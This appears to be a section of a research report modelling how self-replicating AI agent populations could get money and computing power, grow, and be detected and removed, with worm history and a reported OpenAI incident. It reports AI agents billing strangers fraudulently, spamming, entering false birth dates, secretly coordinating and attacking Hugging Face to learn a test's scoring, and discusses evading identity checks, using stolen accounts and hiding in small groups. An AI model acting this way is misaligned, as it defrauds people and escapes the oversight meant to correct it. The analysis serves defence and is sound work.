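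*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a test in which seven agents were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then made a crude attempt at fraud, using the payment service Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public.

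The seven agents earned nothing. They used about $2,800 of computing, or $133 per agent per day, and spent another $360 on purchases, although most chose to be inactive much of the time. This is weak evidence about what fraud could earn, because the researchers cancelled the invoices before anyone could pay. A criminal would also give an agent better instructions and a less conspicuous plan. The test does show that ordinary spam controls can quickly block an agent that sends too many messages.

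### Whether sellers could refuse to deal with AI copies

Even a copy with income needs someone to sell or rent it hardware, and an AI system can't legally sign a rental contract or own a company. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes thought this obstacle wouldn't be decisive, because copies might rent through shell companies or buy gaming cards in shops. The three estimated that gaming cards made up at least a tenth of the computing power then used for inference.

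Some AI safety researchers think it would be hard to stop AI-run crime but relatively easy to stop the copies from spending the proceeds on computing power. Governments could require companies that rent out AI chips to check who their customers are.

Others reply that small purchases are very hard to police. Copies could pay people to buy cards in shops, have deliveries sent to intermediaries, or set up fake AI startups. If one group of countries tightened its rules, another might keep looser ones to attract business. One participant in this debate had recently rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Renting those 24 chips would cost about $1,700 a day at current prices.

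The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The researcher who argued most fully that small purchases would continue also expected the copies to be shut out of most of the chip supply, and expected sellers to handle newer chips more carefully. Reaching 10,000 chips would take more than 400 purchases of 24. Identity checks may therefore be a good way to keep copies from getting a lot of hardware, even if they rarely keep them from getting some.

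Checks slow growth even when copies can get around them, because doing so raises F, the money needed to start another copy. With F at $496, copies that each earn $88.50 a day on an H100 double in number every 19 days. If each new copy also needs a $500 false identity, the doubling time rises to 39 days. But if one identity is enough to rent eight chips, it adds only about $63 per chip, and the doubling time is 22 days. Checks would therefore slow growth much more if sellers also limited how many chips a new customer could rent.

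The business tests provide little evidence on whether an agent could pass such checks, because Andon Labs gave each business a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, which would be the hardest things for a copy to get on its own. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and that Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Neon entered made-up birth dates twice.

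A copy that buys its hardware can also get by on less income than one that rents. Suppose a copy runs a compressed model on a gaming computer that costs $5,000 and uses $5 of electricity a day. If it earns $60 a day and spends the $55 surplus on more computers for new copies, the population grows by 1.1% a day and doubles in about nine weeks. The same income wouldn't cover the rent on an H100. The copy could also survive on its own computer if its income fell to $5 a day, whereas it would soon lose a rented machine if it couldn't pay the rent. But the computer needs space and a person to plug it in, and that person could report it or unplug it.

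### Stolen computing power

AI copies that run on stolen computing power avoid the cost of renting it. Guan and colleagues argue that their AI worm spreads at zero marginal cost to the attacker, because the machines it captures run the computation for the next attack. The attacker pays only for the initial release. In the reinvestment equation, c is zero, and F is the computing time needed to break into another machine.

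Using that computing time still leaves the population with less for other work. An attempt by the 54-gigabyte model takes at least 40 minutes on an H100. If one attempt in three succeeds, each new host takes two hours of chip time, worth about $6 at current rents, which is far less than the $496 it costs to rent an H100 for a week.

The population still grows only if captured chips stay captured, on average, for longer than one chip takes to capture another. That takes two hours in this example, but if good targets were scarce, finding and entering each one could take 100 hours of chip time, or just over four days.

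The limit then becomes the number of machines the copies can find and break into. Guan and colleagues expect AI to increase this number. Designing an attack for a particular target used to take an expert's time, so attackers concentrated on valuable targets. An agent that runs on stolen chips can spend hours on a machine that no human expert would have bothered with. But most such machines have no AI chip, so they add little computing power.

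Stolen accounts could supply more computing power. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any cloud computing or paid AI service passwords it found on captured machines, but they note that a future worm could use them. With an account that is allowed to rent AI chips, a worm could start copies in a data centre without breaking into the servers there. The account's owner would get the bill, though, and eight H100s would add about $566 a day. A large customer might overlook that for weeks, but a small company would probably notice much sooner.

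Paying honestly for rented machines avoids this risk, because there is no victim who might complain. A population could use both methods, growing quickly on stolen chips and renting a few machines as a reserve. Ten rented H100s would cost about $708 a day. If defenders cleared every stolen machine but missed the rented ones, the population could start again from those.

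## Detection and removal as a limit on growth

Even a population with plenty of chips and money stops growing if its copies disappear as fast as new ones appear. For AI copies, the loss rate is the least certain number in the growth equation, because the replication experiments had no defenders. A simple model shows how high the loss rate would need to be to stop growth. Past worm outbreaks and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 give some idea of how quickly defenders act.

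### The loss rate that stops independent copies

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population of independent copies grows only if κq > μ, where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of copies each success adds, and μ is the share of the population lost per attempt.

Suppose each attempt takes a day, each success adds one copy, and 33% of attempts succeed, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests. The outcome then depends on the daily losses:

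| Copies lost per day | Net change per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | +33% | doubles in 2.1 days |
| 10% | +23% | doubles in 3 days |
| 20% | +13% | doubles in 5.3 days |
| 30% | +3% | doubles in 23 days |
| 40% | −7% | halves in 10 days |

At the break-even loss rate of 33% per day, defenders have three days on average to remove a copy before it replaces itself. With the same success rate and Palisade's 54 minutes per attempt, they would have less than three hours. At the Toronto worm's average doubling time of 38 hours, they would have about 55 hours.

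Defenders can also make more attempts fail. If patches and better passwords halved the success rate to 16.5%, a population losing 20% of its copies per day would shrink by 3.5% per day instead of doubling every five days. Defenders can do this without knowing where the copies are.

### Why cooperating agents might need a minimum number

A population of 10 independent copies has the same growth rate as one of 10,000, so its size doesn't affect whether it grows. Crawley and Tanaka show that size does affect growth if agents work together and larger groups are more likely to succeed.

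In the cooperative model, the whole population makes each attempt jointly. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN copies. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

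To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat breaking in and setting up copies as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the remaining cases but multiplies the work by a fixed factor. If the agents divide this work efficiently, the chance of failure falls as a power of their number:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured with N_ref agents, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much additional agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

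N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Doubling the number of agents to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%, and it takes about 463 agents to reach 20%. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would therefore see no sign of growth, although 500 of the same agents could sustain it. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, measure how the success rate changes, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

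The figure of 463 is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical size is about 1,800 agents at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. Each fit has only three data points, and the test didn't involve replication, so there is no good estimate of the critical size for any real system.

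Small changes in the loss rate matter just as much, which helps defenders. If each success doubles the population (κ = 1), raising losses from 20% to 25% per attempt increases the critical size from 463 to about 2,900, and raising them to 30% increases it to about 21,000.

Growth just above the threshold is also slow. With κ = 1, a population of twice the critical size would at first grow by only about 2% per attempt.

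A typical population could still shrink at that size, because the model averages over lucky and unlucky populations. With κ = 1 and 20% losses, a successful attempt multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failed one by 0.8. The model breaks even at a 20% success rate, but one success and four failures leave a population 26% smaller. A typical population holds its size only if about 27.5% of attempts succeed, which requires about 7,800 agents in this example. The difference is much smaller if successes are frequent and each adds only a few copies.

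### Losses, hosts and additions in the real world

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the loss rate stays constant as the population grows. But a larger population makes more connections and has more victims, so defenders may notice it sooner. In the example with κ = 1, each doubling of the population raises the success rate by about two percentage points. If each doubling also raised the loss rate by slightly more than that, the population would never reach a size at which it could grow.

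The loss rate per copy could also fall as the population grows. Suppose defenders can remove at most 100 copies per day, and independent copies again grow by 33% per day before losses. The defenders can eliminate a population of fewer than about 300 copies, but a larger one outgrows them. There is therefore a critical population size even if the copies don't cooperate. A team that removes each copy by hand has a fixed capacity, which is a good reason to automate removal.

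The model also leaves out shortages of computers and passwords. As copies occupy more of the available hosts, fewer attempts succeed, and the population settles at a size where additions equal losses. With a 33% success rate at the start and 20% daily losses, it would fill about 39% of the hosts. This estimate assumes that copies can return to a host after they are removed. If defenders fix the flaw each time they remove a copy, the pool of available hosts shrinks and the population eventually dies out.

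The weakest assumption is probably that a success adds copies in proportion to the existing population. This makes sense if one agent finds a password that all the others can use to start more copies. It doesn't if the group breaks into a single server with room for 100 copies, because that adds 100 whether the group has 50 members or 5,000. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, additions of 100 at a time would hold the population at about 75 agents, so it would not take off.

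Coordination may also become harder as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka consider a case in which a shared communication channel gradually fills up, which raises the critical size from 463 to about 550. If the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, no population can grow. In another case, agents increasingly get in one another's way, and only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

### How quickly defenders had to stop worms

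Defenders have the least time when a replicator spreads automatically. According to *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, defenders had about seven hours to act against Code Red, roughly the time the worm needed to infect half of the vulnerable machines. To limit it to 1% of those machines, they would have had only about four and a half hours.

This deadline applies to a measure that stops every copy at once, such as a filter that recognises the worm's data wherever it appears. If defenders instead block infected machines one at a time, the worm's growth depends on how quickly they block each one. A machine infected with Code Red infected 1.8 others per hour at first, so defenders had to block each infected machine within 33 minutes on average to stop the worm's growth.

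In 2003, David Moore and colleagues simulated both defences against a worm that sent ten probes per second and could infect as many machines as Code Red. Even if every network took part, keeping infections below 1% required blocking each infected machine within about 20 minutes, or starting to filter the worm's data everywhere within about two hours. Slammer infected most of its targets within ten minutes, so any defence that depended on human decisions would have been too late.

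An AI population that doubled every hour in a pool of 500,000 suitable machines would reach 1% of them in about 12 hours. Defenders would have more time than they had against Code Red, but filters would be harder to design because an AI agent can write a different attack for each target, while Code Red sent the same data to all of them.

Throttling, another option, limits how fast a computer can make new connections. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* describes it as a way to slow an epidemic, not end it, while people patch and clean up machines. Throttling combined with removal could end one, though. If throttling halved the copying rate in the earlier example, losses of 20% per day would be enough to shrink the population. Throttling works only if the replicator's traffic looks different from normal traffic, as it does for a worm that sends thousands of probes per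 second. An agent that spends hours working on each target might make too few connections for the limit to affect it.

### Stopping growth and removing the last copy

Defenders can stop a population from growing long before they have removed it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls stopping the growth containment and removing the population threat neutralisation. Defenders can contain a population by cutting off networks or computing power, but dormant copies may start again when people restore access. He therefore argues that defenders must neutralise the threat before they lift the restrictions.

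The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 shows how different the two tasks are. Before spreading, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address a few hours into the outbreak, which stopped most copies from spreading. But this didn't patch any machines or restore any encrypted files, and versions without a working kill switch soon appeared. In August 2018, a variant shut down production at several factories of the chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without scanning it.

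Clean-up can also take years when nobody resists it. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, infected several million machines. In 2009, security companies and internet registries took control of many of the web addresses its copies used to fetch instructions, and its operators later abandoned it. Hadi Asghari and colleagues reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected and that national clean-up campaigns had had no visible effect. If the peak was between four and eight million, the number of infected machines had halved about once every two to three years.

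Conficker's remaining copies did little harm without instructions, so many owners had no pressing reason to remove them. An AI agent might not need outside instructions.

*Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (2016) divides the time needed to clear a network into two periods. Defenders first have to raise the removal rate high enough, then keep it there until the last infection is gone. The second period can be much longer. If defenders raise daily losses to 40% in a population of 10,000 copies that still adds 33% per day, eliminating every copy would take about four months. If they also prevented new copies, it would take less than four weeks.

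Ending the effort early loses much of this progress. At 20% daily losses, one remaining copy could grow back to 10,000 in about ten weeks. It would have roughly a 60% chance of dying out first, but if ten copies remained, the chance of all their lines dying out would be less than 1%. The Toronto worm grew back from a single missed agent.

### Agents that recruited other agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of AI agents grew inside OpenAI without copying itself. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to be in contact with one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared service for installing software.

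METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed how the group grew. An agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

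Crawley and Tanaka count recruitment as population growth because an agent that joins can help recruit others. By that definition, this was a real case of fast growth among cooperating agents. The number of participants rose from one to more than 50 in less than a day, between five and six doublings. It then took several days to rise another 24-fold.

OpenAI started all of these agents and supplied their chips, and it launched more of them on 10 and 11 July. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how quickly agents could find computers and set up copies on their own. The total of 1,200 includes agents whose runs had already ended, so it isn't the number running at any one time.

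Some agents were more likely to join than others, just as a worm can infect only some computers. Those that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that its models had never solved. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might therefore have slowed recruitment even if nobody had found the board.

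The dates show that people can notice agents' activity without understanding it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the test and found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but the on-call team decided not to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service.

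OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also deleted the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board the next day. Deleting the old board interrupted the group but didn't remove the cause, because the model behind most of the activity had trained while an earlier board was available, and OpenAI hadn't changed it.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, 11 days after the new board appeared, and began stopping the test runs. On 20 July it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, and it disclosed its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen Hugging Face credentials when OpenAI asked for help revoking them. Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing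 who was responsible, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

In eleven days, a self-copying population that doubled every 2.1 days would grow 38-fold, while one that doubled every hour would run out of suitable chips well before the eleven days were up. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. If this process reliably removed copies within half an hour, it would stop even a population that made one successful copy per agent every 54 minutes. However, OpenAI can do this only on computers it controls.

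### Whether defenders could find every copy

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes argue in a 2024 METR paper that AI copies could spread across many hidden groups of computers, and that it would be impractical for authorities to find and shut down most of them. Air and colleagues similarly say there is "no single off switch" for agents that leave the system where they started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no single organisation would have the authority to shut down agents spread across many organisations, and that copies an organisation thinks it has retired could still be running.

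These arguments are about what could happen and aren't based on observations of populations that survived a serious search. They are also more convincing for small groups than for large ones. Some researchers who think AI copies would be hard to eliminate compare them with insurgent groups and criminal hackers, who often survive for years despite determined efforts to stop them. But even these researchers don't expect the copies to get most of the world's chips.

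Suppose there are 100 separate groups, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year. They would find about 90, but their chance of finding all 100 would be less than one in 30,000. This assumes that finding one group doesn't help defenders find another. If all the groups used the same stolen account or the same software flaw, a single discovery could expose most of them.

AI copies would also leave traces. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of evidence that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers. An agent that uses such a service has to contact it for every step of its reasoning, and a few companies provide most of the leading models. Unusual bills and purchases of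 computing power could also be evidence.

This would work well against agents made of text files, which depend on a model service, but much less well against copies that carry their own weights. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that agents running entirely on local hardware leave fewer traces outside that hardware. They expect the most capable agents to keep relying on large cloud providers, but Qwen3.6-27B already replicated in Palisade's tests while running on a single chip. The methods are also untested, because there were no confirmed cases to try them on when the paper appeared in June 2026.

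Payments would become harder to hide as a population grew. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes thought copies might make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from fraud. Fraud on that scale would involve many victims, banks and police forces. A group that needed only enough money to rent eight chips would attract much less attention.

Whether electricity use reveals AI copies also depends on scale. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four household ovens. Ten thousand H100s would need about 13 megawatts. An electricity company would certainly notice that at a single site, but might not notice it across 1,250 sites with one server at each. Copies on stolen chips in a data centre would add little to its normal power use. Heat and power are therefore much weaker warning signs for AI copies than for Freitas's nanomachines, which would give off a megawatt of heat per kilogram.

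The evidence that detection and removal can limit the size of a replicator population is stronger than the evidence that they can eliminate it. Large populations need many chips, and most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies that can inspect and switch off their own machines. Small populations could run in places where nobody has a strong reason to look. Removing the last copies might require measures that do more damage than the copies would. Gruetzemacher's most extreme options include shutting down power supplies, which he warns could endanger people on life support.

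### When slow growth helps defenders

If defenders notice a population when it reaches a certain size, slow growth gives them more time to respond. Suppose they detect it at 1,000 copies and need 11 days to respond. By the end of those 11 days, a population that doubles every day would have about two million copies, while one that doubles every 23 days would have about 1,400. The same response could easily contain the slower population but would have almost no chance against the faster one.

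The result is different if each copy has its own risk of discovery, because a copy that takes longer to make a successor is exposed to that risk for longer. If copies made a tenth as many attempts, the 33% daily growth before losses would fall to 3.3%, and the population would survive only if the average copy lasted at least 30 days. Slower growth would help the population only if being less active reduced losses more than tenfold.

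Some losses don't depend on how active a copy is. Owners reinstall software, replace computers and close accounts for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A slow population would stop growing if this happened about once a month on the machines it ran on, even if nobody knew the population existed. On neglected machines, the population could last much longer. If it lost 2% of its copies a day, it would double every 53 days and take about two years to grow from one copy to 10,000.

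Two years is enough time for defenders to patch flaws and improve monitoring, but only if they know what to look for. Otherwise, the delay mainly gives the population more chances to find new hosts.

Staying in small, separate groups could also make growth harder for agents that depend on cooperation. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 1,000 agents working together would succeed about 22% of the time, slightly more than the 20% they need to grow. If defenders split them into 50 disconnected groups of 20, each group would succeed only about 11% of the time and would be expected to shrink, even if defenders removed no agents.
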